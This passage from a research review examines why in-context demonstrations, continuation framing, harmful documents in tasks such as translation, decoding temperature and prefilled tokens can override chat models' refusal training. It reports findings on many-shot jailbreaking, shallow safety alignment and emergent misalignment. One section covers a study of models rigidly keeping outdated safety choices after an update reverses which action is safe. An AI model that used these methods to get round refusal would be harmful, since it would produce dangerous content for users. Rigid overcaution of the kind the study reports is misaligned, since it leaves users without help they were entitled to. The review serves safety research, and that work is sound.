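The Bayesian curve was clearly better only at predicting the rest of a GINC curve from its first 5%. But with the first 10%, the power law's average error was slightly lower. On the chat models, most differences between the curves were not statistically significant, and the logistic curve had the lowest average error.

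The networks trained on GINC are still useful because their true priors are known. The five sources were equally common in the training data, and the fitted priors came out roughly equal. Arora and colleagues then trained the networks further to favour one source, as a simple model of post-training. A little supervised training changed the prior a lot but left the networks' knowledge of the other sources mostly intact. Larger networks needed more training before the disfavoured sources stopped re-emerging in context.

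Direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred text more likely relative to rejected text, had a broader effect in Arora and colleagues' experiments. It changed the fitted answer probabilities for every source, including the favoured one, and all four curves fitted worse as training went on. So even in these toy networks, some kinds of post-training do more than change the prior.

Arora and colleagues tested the chat models on two sets of reasoning questions, three sets of yes-or-no personality questions and a set of harmful requests built from HarmBench, which is the only set that concerns refusal. They measured the probability of a fixed opening phrase that all the demonstrated answers shared, rather than classifying whole answers as compliant or not, so a model that complied in other words would have scored as if it had not complied.

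The Bayesian curve fitted the harmful requests much worse than the personality questions. Its errors on personality questions were between 0.01 and 0.11 for all seven models. On HarmBench they ranged from 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.21 for Gemma 2B, where the typical error was larger than the average probability. Part of the difference may come from dividing the errors by very small probabilities. The other curves did about as badly, so the HarmBench results don't favour a rival formula. Given these results, the claim that Bayesian laws accurately predict the return of suppressed behaviour looks too strong for refusal.

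The most direct evidence about safety training comes from comparing two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the pretrained Base model and the post-trained Instruct model. Post-training lowered the fitted prior on all the unsafe behaviours, but with enough demonstrations the fitted posterior of both models still approached 1. Arora and colleagues conclude that post-training changes only the model's prior over tasks, not its knowledge of them.

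Their own fitted values suggest that it changed more than that:

| Fitted value | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| P⁺ on HarmBench | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| K on HarmBench | 0.015 | 0.035 |
| P⁺ on personality questions | 0.53–0.63 | 0.98–1.00 |
| K on personality questions | 0.11–0.16 | 0.03–0.07 |

On HarmBench, the ceiling fell by more than half. The posterior in this formula is the weight of the demonstrated task, not the probability of a compliant answer, so a model can have a posterior close to 1 and still produce the compliant opening only 39% of the time. If 0.39 is a real ceiling on compliance, post-training gave the Instruct model some protection that more demonstrations would not remove.

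The lower ceiling could have less encouraging explanations. The Instruct model may have complied in different words, or its curve may still have been rising when the tests ended, in which case the ceiling is an extrapolation. The values of K are even harder to interpret, because the evidence from each demonstration is K × ln(P⁺/P⁻), which also depends on the two probabilities. The comparison supports the claim that post-training lowers this model's prior on harmful behaviour. It doesn't show that post-training does nothing else, which is the claim that matters for whether training can give lasting protection.

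### Steering as a change of prior

A researcher who could change the prior directly would have a stronger test than fitting curves to existing models. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, argue that steering does this. A steering vector is the same whatever the context contains, so it should shift the log odds of a behaviour by the same amount whether the model has seen no demonstrations or a hundred. A change in the prior would have that effect too. Their full formula is

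log posterior odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

N is the number of demonstrations, and m is the steering strength, which can be negative. The constant b is the log prior odds without steering, a converts steering strength into log odds, and γ sets the weight of the evidence. When α is between 0 and 1, the exponent makes each further demonstration count for less. With α = 0.5, evidence grows as the square root of N, as in the invented example above.

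In that example, steering that multiplied the prior odds by a thousand would leave 10 doublings to make up instead of 20, so the model would need about 100 demonstrations to reach even odds instead of 400. Equally strong steering in the opposite direction would raise the number to about 900. Because the effects of steering and demonstrations add in log odds, modest steering can change behaviour suddenly when the demonstrations have already brought the model close to even odds.

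Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with up to 128 demonstrations. They used five sets of questions asking whether the model would make a certain statement. Three sets concerned psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, and two concerned nihilistic beliefs. In every demonstration, the answer was the "Yes" or "No" that matched the trait. For each set, they made a steering vector by subtracting the model's average internal activity on one group of examples from its average on a contrasting group.

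The results matched the formula closely. The probability of a matching answer followed a sigmoid both as N^(1−α) increased and as steering became stronger. Steering towards the trait shifted the demonstration curve to the left, so the model needed fewer demonstrations, and steering away from it shifted the curve to the right. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to some steering strengths and predicted the probabilities at others. The held-out predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measurements over the five sets. The correlation was 0.97 for the number of demonstrations at which the trait became more likely than not.

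The pattern also appeared in other models. The overall held-out correlation was 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B, 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.98 for the larger Llama-3.1-70B, which needed far fewer demonstrations. The correlation was 0.96 on a task whose demonstrations swapped the usual labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences, and 0.87 for traits that the model already tended to endorse.

These correlations are high, but the test was fairly easy in some ways. The formula has four adjustable numbers for each set of questions, and predicting behaviour at one steering strength from nearby strengths is mostly interpolation. The fits use averages over 100 sequences of examples, so they are weak evidence about individual prompts. Strong steering broke the pattern and pushed the answers towards 50%. In another model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

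More importantly, none of these experiments measured refusal. Bigelow and colleagues present their formula as a way to predict when many demonstrations will overcome safety training, but their evidence comes from questions with short fixed answers, mostly "Yes" or "No". The alternative to a refusal is a long and varied answer to a harmful request, which developers directly train models not to give. In Anthropic's results, it took fewer demonstrations to change the personality answers than to overcome refusal, which suggests that this difference matters. Refusal may follow the same formula with a lower prior, but the correlation of 0.98 is not evidence that it does.

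### What follows from a small prior

If safety training leaves harmful behaviour with a tiny but non-zero prior, a long enough context might always be able to bring it back. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a theorem to this effect. They write the model's distribution over texts as a mixture of an ill-behaved component, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊:

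P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

In this formula, α is the prior of the ill-behaved component and is unrelated to the exponents above. Every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 and +1. The theorem requires the ill-behaved component to have an average score no higher than some negative number γ, whatever prompt comes first. It also requires that component to be *distinguishable*, which means that each further sentence it produces gives, on average, more than β nats of evidence for P₋ over P₊.

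Under these conditions, for any small positive number ε, there is a prompt that brings the average score of the whole model below γ + ε. Its length in sentences is at most

(1/β) × [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

With a prior of one in a million, evidence that doubles the odds with each sentence (β = ln 2) and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 25 sentences, by the same arithmetic as in the worked example. Making the prior a thousand times smaller adds only 10 more.

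Wolf and colleagues summarise the result as applying to any behaviour that the model has some probability of showing, but the theorem also requires the model to contain a persistently harmful component that the context can select. A model that produces a harmful sentence one time in a million, at random and regardless of what comes before, has no such component, so no prompt can raise its probability of harmful behaviour. It would be safer than a model with an equally rare but consistent harmful persona, even though a test of isolated requests would give both the same score.

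The main question is therefore whether real chat models contain such components. Wolf and colleagues argue that any model can be divided into better- and worse-behaved parts, for instance by the sources of its training data, but they leave open how well distinct components describe real models. Their experiments on Llama 2 models used separately fine-tuned models as stand-ins, because there is no natural way to extract the true components. The experiments also tested agreeableness and opposition to immigration rather than refusal.

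Training may do more than lower the prior. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times larger for the Llama 2 chat model than for the pretrained one. They conjecture that reinforcement learning makes unwanted behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from normal behaviour, so that less evidence is needed to bring it back. In the formula, a fivefold increase in β would more than cancel a cut in the prior from one in a million to one in 10³⁰. However, the estimates come from stand-in models, so they are weak evidence for the conjecture.

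The theorem also shows only that a suitable prompt exists. It doesn't establish how often ordinary conversations would have the same effect, and it guarantees nothing if the required prompt is longer than a product accepts. If the harmful component survives training, the theorem is a reason to doubt that lowering the prior can be a complete solution.

### Do language models follow Bayes' rule?

Taken literally, the Bayesian account predicts more than the shape of a curve, and language models seem to violate some of these further predictions. One is the *martingale property*. Suppose a Bayesian learner gives "yes" a probability of 30%. The next example may raise or lower that probability, but its average over all possible next examples, weighted by how likely the learner thinks each one is, must still be 30%. Otherwise, the learner could predict how its estimate would change on average, and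 should already have made that change.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested language models for this property in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*. According to *AutoElicit* (2024), they show that a Bayesian learner must have the property when the order of the data carries no information, and find that language models violate it. They conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

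More recently, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found similar evidence in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. They tested whether models' beliefs were consistent with one another and whether they matched a posterior calculated outside the model. Across different scenarios, the models generally violated Bayes' rule when updating their beliefs in context. However, *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* accepts, based on experiments with small transformers, that a trained network can come close to exact Bayesian predictions in controlled tasks.

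These findings rule out a literal version of the account, in which a chat model carries out exact Bayesian inference. They leave room for a looser version, in which demonstrations shift the log odds in a regular way that resembles the weighing of evidence. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) notes that researchers still often regard in-context learning as approximately Bayesian, but "approximately" can cover large departures from Bayes' rule. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that under their likelihood function, evidence should grow in proportion to N. The discount may be a good description, but Bayes' rule does not predict it, and they add it to match the power laws seen in earlier work.

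The effects of position and length on refusal are also hard to explain with a simple tally. A sum is the same in any order, yet Chen and colleagues found that one refusal example had a far larger effect after the final request than at the start of the context. Xie and colleagues found that reordering four examples changed the accuracy of their small networks by 10 to 40%. A more elaborate Bayesian model could allow the source of a text to change partway through, which would make recent evidence count for more. But it would need assumptions about how often sources change, and with enough of these it could fit almost any result.

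Task inference probably doesn't explain the effect of random padding, even if it explains the effect of demonstrations. Meaningless tokens should be about equally probable whether the source of the text complies or refuses, so they shouldn't change the model's estimate of which it is. But Hadeliya and colleagues found that padding changed refusal rates, raising them in some models and lowering them in others.

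Even a perfect fit would not show how a network produces the behaviour. Arora and colleagues claim only that a Bayesian interpretation is compatible with what the models do, because other formulas fit equally well. A sigmoid in particular is weak evidence, since the logistic curve they tested has the same general shape, and they chose that curve only because it levels off at both ends.

The additivity that Bigelow and colleagues found is more specific, but it too may have a simpler explanation. A language model gives each token a score before converting the scores to probabilities, and the log odds of "Yes" against "No" are exactly the difference between those two tokens' scores. If demonstrations and steering each add something to that difference, their effects will add in log odds whether or not anything in the network represents a hypothesis about the speaker. The layers between the steering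 vector and the output could have mixed the two effects in a more complicated way, so additivity wasn't guaranteed. But we would also expect it if the demonstrations only strengthened the model's tendency to repeat the kind of answer they contain.

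## Why do some kinds of context override refusal more than others?

If demonstrations act as evidence about the task, their effect depends on which of their features a model uses. A demonstration of compliance contains a harmful request, an answer in a certain style, a layout in which answers follow requests, and a match between the particular request and its answer. Experiments on harmless tasks suggest that models often get more from the general form of the examples than from this match. That could help explain why a chat model responds to the type of task in its context even when the content should make it refuse.

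### What a demonstration conveys

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3's 175 billion, on simple classification and multiple-choice tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive. They gave the models 16 worked examples. When they replaced the correct answers in the examples with random ones, performance usually fell by no more than 5 percentage points.

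Other changes hurt performance more. It mostly fell by 3 to 16 points when the example questions came from unrelated text. It fell by 5 to 16 points when random English words replaced the possible answers, at least in models set up to predict the answer from the question. Examples with only questions or only answers were about as useful as no examples, or worse. Min and colleagues conclude that examples mainly show the model what the inputs look like, which answers are possible and how the two are formatted together. The link between question and answer comes from the model's pretraining.

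Some individual results differ from these averages. On one set of financial sentences, random labels lowered the score of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, by nearly 14 points. Min and colleagues also cite a later correction by Kim and colleagues (2022), who found that reversing the labels, instead of randomising them, substantially lowered classification performance.

A second correction concerns model size. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) distinguish *task recognition*, in which a model identifies a familiar task from the examples and applies what it already knows, from *task learning*, in which it picks up a new link between questions and answers. They isolated recognition by randomising the answers, as Min and colleagues had done. For learning, they removed all task descriptions and replaced each possible answer with an arbitrary symbol,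 such as a number, so the model could succeed only by working out which symbol went with which kind of input.

Pan and colleagues tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters on 16 classification datasets. When the examples had random answers, even the smallest models beat chance by 5 to 10 points after 8 examples, but performance barely improved with larger models or more examples. When arbitrary symbols replaced the natural answers, small models learned little, while large ones kept improving with more examples. After 16 examples, GPT-3 and the largest OPT model did as well with symbols as with the correct natural answers.

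Large models can therefore learn from the content of examples as well as their form. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this learning might still be a kind of recognition, in which the model maps unfamiliar symbols onto concepts from pretraining.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities, recognition and learning, compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) found that models recognised some tasks even when no examples resembled the test case, and that adding similar examples did not help them recognise others, which suggests that recognition depends on the task itself.

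None of these experiments involved harmful requests, and most used pretrained models from before 2024, so applying the results to refusal takes some guesswork. Claude 2.0's refusals had hardly changed after 8 demonstrations, and its compliance was still rising at 205. If the model only had to recognise compliance as a familiar task, the first few demonstrations should have had most of the effect and later ones should have added little.

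This has at least two possible explanations. The model may have been learning a new link between harmful requests and answers, which takes more examples. Or it may have recognised the task early but needed a lot of evidence to overcome a strong prior for refusing, which the classification tasks didn't have. Pan and colleagues cite a study by Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) in which instruction tuning, a kind of post-training, strengthened a model's existing associations more than its ability to learn new ones. That finding doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because it would lead us to expect chat models to need many demonstrations under either one.

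Min and colleagues also hypothesise that instructions work much as demonstrations do, by prompting a model to use an ability it already has. If this is right, a plain instruction to summarise or translate could set the task as firmly as a long run of examples, which would help explain why refusal can fail when the context contains no examples.

### Tasks that safety training covers poorly

A chat model could identify its task correctly and still go wrong because its safety training never covered that task. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed this as one of two general reasons why safety training fails, and called it *mismatched generalisation*. Pretraining gives a model abilities that extend to a far wider range of inputs than safety training covers. Outside the range of safety training, the model may still be able to help but have no trained tendency to refuse.

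The other reason they give is *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and these aims sometimes conflict. For example, post-training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions, so an input that is harmless in one respect and harmful in another can push the model towards both complying and refusing.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. If refusal fails because the safety data left out some tasks, adding those tasks should fix it. If it fails because objectives compete, a model may fail even on tasks that its safety training covered, and more data would help only by changing the balance between the objectives.

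Fu and colleagues' early results fit mismatched generalisation, since their models were more willing to summarise harmful documents than to translate them. *SG-Bench* (2024) gives a reason to expect such gaps. Developers design safety training around tasks in which the model writes an answer and pay little attention to tasks in which it judges or classifies something, and no training set can cover every type of prompt. Fu, Xiao and colleagues later acted on the same diagnosis in *Cross-Task Defense*, building a set of safety training examples for models that process harmful documents in tasks such as summarising and translating.

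Differences between tasks persist in recent models. In tests by Chu and colleagues, about half of all translations of harmful texts were harmful. For an average text, Qwen3 produced harmful output on about four of the nine tasks, while Llama 3 was the most resistant of the nine models. In-context learning alone can't easily explain such large differences between models, because all nine can follow an instruction to translate or summarise. Differences in post-training seem a likelier cause, although differences in ability could also contribute.

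Chu and colleagues describe models as refusing harmful tasks but not harmful content. On their account, developers mostly train models to reject requests that are harmful as stated, and the models then process whatever material comes with a harmless request. In one follow-up test, harmful output fell substantially when they explicitly told the models to check the material for safety. This supports their account and suggests that the models could often identify the harm but did not act on it by default.

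A developer might not consider some of these outputs failures. Chu and colleagues argue that a model should meet the standard of professional translators, and they cite a code of ethics that requires translators to refuse material that could harm the public interest. But a developer might reasonably let a model translate a hateful text for a content moderator or a historian. The difference between tasks would then partly reflect policy. The classifier that judged the outputs was also only about 80% accurate on responses that people had labelled.

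*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison because the tested models' safety training is known. It tested two safety-trained versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Both versions responded safely every time when the harmful objective was explicit. When they had to infer the objective from separate pieces of information, 18% of one version's responses and 45% of the other's were unsafe.

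The model could evidently work out the objective in cases where its refusal training did not generalise, as mismatched generalisation predicts. After the extra safety training, the two versions also refused 41% and 36% of the harmless XSTest requests, compared with 1.6% for the original model. So a developer can make a model refuse far more often overall and still leave gaps in its refusal of harmful requests.

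Mismatched generalisation is hard to test, though, because outsiders rarely know what a commercial model's safety data contained. They tend to infer that a task was poorly covered because the model failed on it, and that reasoning can explain any failure. Researchers can test the explanation only if they know or control which tasks the safety data covers.

### Behaviour to continue or information to consult

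The same harmful text can affect a model very differently depending on how the context presents it, and thin coverage of certain tasks doesn't readily explain why. The most careful evidence of this difference comes from research on *emergent misalignment*, in which a model exposed to one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. Researchers first observed it after fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin and colleagues (2025) found that examples in the context could also cause it.

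*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Afonin and colleagues explained the effect as a conflict between safety and following the context. To support this, Afonin and colleagues showed that instructions to prioritise the context strengthened the effect. Liu and colleagues object that "context" is too broad a term here, because a demonstration shows how to answer, a document supplies claims to evaluate, and a software tool's output reports something from outside the conversation. They therefore kept the harmful text the same and varied how they presented it.

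In the main experiment, the context contained eight pieces of reckless advice about either finance or extreme sports. In one condition, they were demonstrations, each with a user's question and an assistant's harmful answer. In the other, the same answers appeared word for word as excerpts from documents, without the questions. Liu and colleagues then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 64 questions, mostly on other subjects. They did this with ten sets of advice for each topic, which gave 640 answers per condition.

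A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

| Topic of the advice | Misaligned after demonstrations | Misaligned after documents | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 30.6% | 0.6% | 30.0 (19.8 to 41.1) |
| Extreme sports | 32.3% | 0.8% | 31.6 (22.0 to 41.6) |

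The gap was positive for all ten sets of advice on each topic. Some of the 64 questions touched on money or physical risk, so Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis on 35 questions unrelated to either topic and found gaps of 27.4 points for finance and 30.0 for sports. With 35 new questions and four layouts, the gaps ranged from 51 to 68 points, although those questions were chosen to bring out bad traits. Documents produced no misaligned answers in seven of the eight combinations of layout and topic. In the eighth, 11.4% of answers were misaligned.

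### Which part of the presentation matters?

Demonstrations and documents differ in several ways at once, including their headings, their layout and the presence of questions. Liu and colleagues separated some of these differences by presenting one set of financial advice in eight ways, with 128 answers for each:

| Presentation of the same harmful advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
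| Documents | 0% |
| Documents without a heading | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as negative examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| Record of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| The same record, with an instruction to continue the pattern | 52.3% |
| Documents, with an instruction to continue the pattern | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer layout had almost no effect when the answers were labelled as something other than the assistant's own behaviour. Documents became even more harmful than demonstrations when the model was instructed to continue their pattern. Liu and colleagues conclude that the important difference is *continuation framing*, which presents text as behaviour for the model to carry on. Without it, the model treats the text as information to consult.

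Continuation framing was not enough by itself to produce misaligned answers. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues paired each harmful text, on finance or sports, with a safe one of almost the same length. An instruction to continue the harmful text produced misaligned answers to 54.3% of the unrelated questions for each topic. The same instruction with safe text produced none. Harmful text without the instruction produced 0% for finance and 1.4% for sports.

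The results with an explicit instruction are less surprising than they may look, because a model that simply follows instructions would continue either good or bad behaviour when told to. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this. The original comparison between demonstrations and documents is more informative about in-context learning because neither condition contained such an instruction.

The apparent source of the text also mattered, but for only one of the two models tested. Liu and colleagues placed the harmful advice either in earlier assistant turns or in a software tool's output, with and without an instruction to continue it. The table gives the rates of misaligned answers, each based on 105 answers.

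| Model and topic | Assistant's turns, without → with instruction | Tool output, without → with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, finance | 4.8% → 52.4% | 0% → 44.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, sports | 1.0% → 45.7% | 1.0% → 45.7% |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 0% → 35.2% | 0% → 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0% → 19.0% | 0% → 1.9% |

Gemini continued the pattern from either source, while Grok mostly continued it only when it came from the assistant's earlier turns. Placing the advice in the assistant's turns had little effect by itself on either model. The evidence that the source mattered for Grok is only suggestive, because the difference of about 34 points for finance and 17 for sports was not statistically significant at the usual threshold after correction for multiple tests.

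Liu and colleagues checked the automatic scores against human labels for 320 answers from the main experiment. The labellers, who did not know which condition each answer came from, judged 31.3% of answers to be misaligned after financial demonstrations and none after financial documents. For sports, the figures were 26.3% and 1.3%. In a second check, one person labelled 80 answers from the later experiments, confirmed all 14 that the model had flagged as misaligned and found 20 more. All 20 came from conditions meant to produce misalignment, so the published rates for those experiments are probably too low.

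### Models that showed no gap

Only some language models show the effect. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers in either condition. Kimi K2.5 showed no clear gap for finance and a small gap of about 6 points when the examples contained false factual beliefs. Grok 4.1 had gaps of 10.9 points for finance and 12.5 for false beliefs. A set of open Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 72 billion parameters showed no consistent gap, even with 128 examples. Most refused or became incoherent instead of following the pattern.

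The tests of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 used only 32 answers per condition. A model that gave no misaligned answers out of 32 could have a true rate of up to about 11%, so these tests rule out an effect as large as Gemini's but not necessarily one as large as Grok's. Still, the variation between models suggests that some developers have trained their models to resist this kind of generalisation, or at least that learning from context doesn't inevitably cause it.

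Liu and colleagues also looked for an internal cause in gpt-oss-20B, an open model. They found a direction in its activations that distinguished harmful text with a continuation instruction from the other conditions. But steering along this direction did not change the rate of misaligned answers any more clearly than steering along control directions did, so the experiment gives no evidence that the direction causes the behaviour.

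### Does continuation framing weaken refusal?

Liu and colleagues measured broad misalignment on harmless questions, such as how to cope with isolation after moving abroad. A normal model would answer these questions, so there was no refusal to overcome, and applying the result to refusal is an inference.

The inference has some support. Demonstrations of compliance with harmful requests also use continuation framing, since they present compliance as the assistant's own behaviour. Changing this framing can also have a large effect. Some inputs made Gemini give misaligned answers 40 to 56% of the time. Adding a system message (an operator instruction that takes priority over the user's) that described the supplied text as untrusted evidence reduced the rate to 0 out of 105 answers in each of four tests. Similarly, Anthropic found that short warnings restored most of Claude 2.0's refusals,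 although warnings could work for reasons other than framing.

A test closer to ordinary use supports the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues had a search system retrieve documents, some of them harmful, for questions about finance and sports. When they presented the documents as neutral evidence, 1.0% of the finance answers and 2.6% of the sports answers were unsafe. Those rates rose to 18.8% and 54.5% when they presented the same documents as behaviour to follow. In this test, the harmful material concerned the same subject as the question, as it usually does in tests of refusal.

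But the number of examples had the opposite effect from the one seen in studies of refusal. After financial demonstrations, Gemini's rate of misaligned answers was about 40% with 2 to 8 examples and 8% with 64, and longer contexts produced more refusals. Liu and colleagues tested only one set of examples, so they can't tell whether the decline came from the number of examples, their content or the length of the input. The contrast is still a reason to doubt that the two effects have exactly the same cause.

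Harmful material in a document can still lead to harmful output, despite the low rates for documents. In Chu and colleagues' experiments, the model translated harmful documents, and half of the translations were harmful. The results probably differ because the tasks did. Liu and colleagues asked questions that the model could answer without using the documents, whereas a translation has to reproduce the document's content. A model can treat a text purely as information and still produce harmful output if its task is to restate that information.

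Continuation framing therefore seems more relevant when the context contains demonstrations of compliance, and thin safety training seems more relevant when harmful material appears inside an ordinary task. Competing objectives could contribute in both cases, because the model's training to follow its context or instructions conflicts with its training to avoid harm.

### Safety rules that ignore the situation

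If safety training teaches a model to respond to particular types of request, the model should also sometimes apply its safety rules too rigidly. Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, tested this by adding information that reverses which action is safe. In one example, an unusual process on a file server appears to be a routine backup job, so the cautious choice is to log it and wait. Then a monitor shows that the process is rapidly overwriting files, as ransomware does, and waiting becomes the harmful choice.

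Choi and Kwon gave 12 models 351 multiple-choice safety dilemmas, each with and without an update of this kind. They measured how often a model that first chose correctly kept its answer after the update made it wrong. They also ran the test on two sets of commonsense questions to check whether the models were simply bad at using new information.

On average, the models kept the outdated answer in 32.4% of the safety dilemmas and 15.1% of the commonsense questions. All 12 models did worse on safety, but the gap was less than 1 percentage point for Qwen3-32B, 12 points for GPT-5.4, 28 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 56 for Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy before the update did not predict the failures. On dilemmas about allocating resources, where every model was more than 90% accurate at first, the share of outdated answers ranged from 14% to 90%.

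To see why the models failed, Choi and Kwon had another model classify 121 written responses from 11 of them. Ten of the models acknowledged the new information in every response, while Llama-3.1-8B did so in 59%. In 76% of all the failures, the model stated that it would not take that kind of action in any situation. So the models usually understood the new information but applied the rule anyway.

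These differ from failures of refusal because the context changed the models' behaviour too little instead of too much. Both could result from training that links safety rules to familiar types of request or action. Such a rule might not apply when harmful content appears in an unfamiliar task, and might still apply when new facts make following it harmful. Choi and Kwon did not test this connection, and their models chose between actions in invented scenarios instead of answering harmful requests.

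Some of the apparent rigidity may also be reasonable caution, since a user can lie about the situation to get a model to do something harmful. In 67% of its 21 classified failures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the update as fabricated or manipulative. Choi and Kwon argue that this caution was excessive, because Claude didn't treat updates this way on the commonsense questions, and because they found similar failures when the new information came from sensors or monitors instead of a written report. They also acknowledge that their test can't fully separate rigidity from justified suspicion, and that making models more responsive to such updates could make them easier to manipulate.

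## How does next-token prediction favour continuing over refusing?

Continuation framing has a large effect on some models, but the experiments on it don't show why a language model should tend to continue a text. Next-token prediction alone doesn't explain why a model would comply rather than refuse, because a refusal is also a series of predicted tokens. The common explanation is that developers train these models to predict the next token, so the models continue whatever pattern the context has established. To be useful, this explanation must also cover when an answer becomes a refusal or a compliant reply, and why it stays that way afterwards.

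### How scores become an answer

The scores that a network gives to the possible next tokens are called *logits*, and the function that converts them into probabilities is called the *softmax*:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. A *decoding rule* then picks one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The chosen token becomes part of the context for the next one.

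Demonstrations and documents affect the answer by changing these scores. Suppose, for example, that an answer can begin only with a refusing word or a complying one. If the refusing word's score is higher by d, the log odds of refusing are d, and the probability of complying is 1 / (1 + e^d).

| Lead of the refusing word (d) | Greedy decoding | Compliance in one random draw | At least one compliance in 50 draws |
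|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Refuses | 1.8% | 60% |
| 2 | Refuses | 11.9% | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | Refuses | 47.5% | Almost certain |
| −0.1 | Complies | 52.5% | Almost certain |

The 60% comes from 1 − 0.982⁵⁰, assuming that the draws are independent.

If a few demonstrations reduce the lead from 4 to 2, greedy decoding will show no change, but the compliance rate under sampling will rise more than sixfold. If they reduce the lead from 0.1 to −0.1, greedy decoding will switch from always refusing to always complying, while the sampled rate will rise by only five percentage points. With many requests, the greedy result changes less abruptly because each request has its own lead, but it still counts only the requests whose lead has fallen below zero.

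Temperature also affects how often a model refuses. The program divides every score by the temperature before applying the softmax, so doubling the temperature halves the lead. A model with a lead of 4 would then comply 11.9% of the time, as if the context had reduced its lead to 2. Two studies of the same model can therefore reach different conclusions about whether a context weakens refusal just because they used different temperatures.

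Real models show a similar gap. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests. The model gave harmful answers to almost none of them under standard decoding, but to 54.9% when the researchers sampled answers under varied decoding settings. Part of that increase presumably comes from the number of attempts, as in the last column of the table.

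### Safety training and the first few tokens

The example stops after one word, but a harmful answer needs many. Leaving aside answers that start as refusals and change course, its probability is roughly a product:

p(harmful answer) = p(compliant opening) × p(harmful continuation | compliant opening)

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability that the model opens with compliance multiplied by the probability that it then continues to comply. Safety training could lower either one. Suppose it reduces the first to 1.8% but leaves the second at 95%. The model then gives a harmful answer 1.7% of the time. If the context raises the first probability to 11.9%, the rate rises to 11.3%, because the model rarely refuses after a compliant opening. If training had also cut the second probability to 5%, the same context would have raised the rate only from 0.1% to 0.6%.

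Qi and colleagues argue that current training mostly lowers the first factor, a pattern they call *shallow safety alignment*. The refusals they collected mostly began with the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the HEx-PHI requests, and a Gemma chat model of similar size opened with "I am unable" for 96.7%.

The pretrained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of the test requests. When each answer was made to begin with one of five refusal phrases, the rates fell to between 2% and 16% for Llama and between 1% and 14% for Gemma, depending on the phrase. The pretrained models could already continue a refusal, so post-training could make a model look safe just by making those opening words likely.

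To check whether post-training had in fact done this, Qi and colleagues compared the pretrained and post-trained models' predictions at each position in a set of harmful answers. They used the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) × ln [P(v) / Q(v)]

P and Q are the post-trained and pretrained models' probabilities for the next token, and the sum runs over every token v. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. In another invented two-way case, where the post-trained model refuses with a probability of 98.2% and the pretrained one with 20%, the divergence is about 1.5 nats.

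For both model families, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model predicted the next words much as the model without safety training did. This measure has a weakness, because late words in a sentence are often easy to predict, so two models can agree on them whatever their training.

The behaviour of Llama-2-7B-Chat gives stronger evidence that much of its refusal depends on the first few tokens of an answer. When an answer already contained 5 tokens of harmful text, the model went on to produce harmful content for 42.1% of requests, and with 40 tokens the rate was 57.0%. Fine-tuning the model on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs raised its rate of harmful compliance, without any harmful text already in the answer, from 1.5% to 88.9%. But the rate after fine-tuning was only 4.6% when Qi and colleagues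 added a penalty that kept predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's and constrained later ones only weakly.

### Why training has most of its effect early

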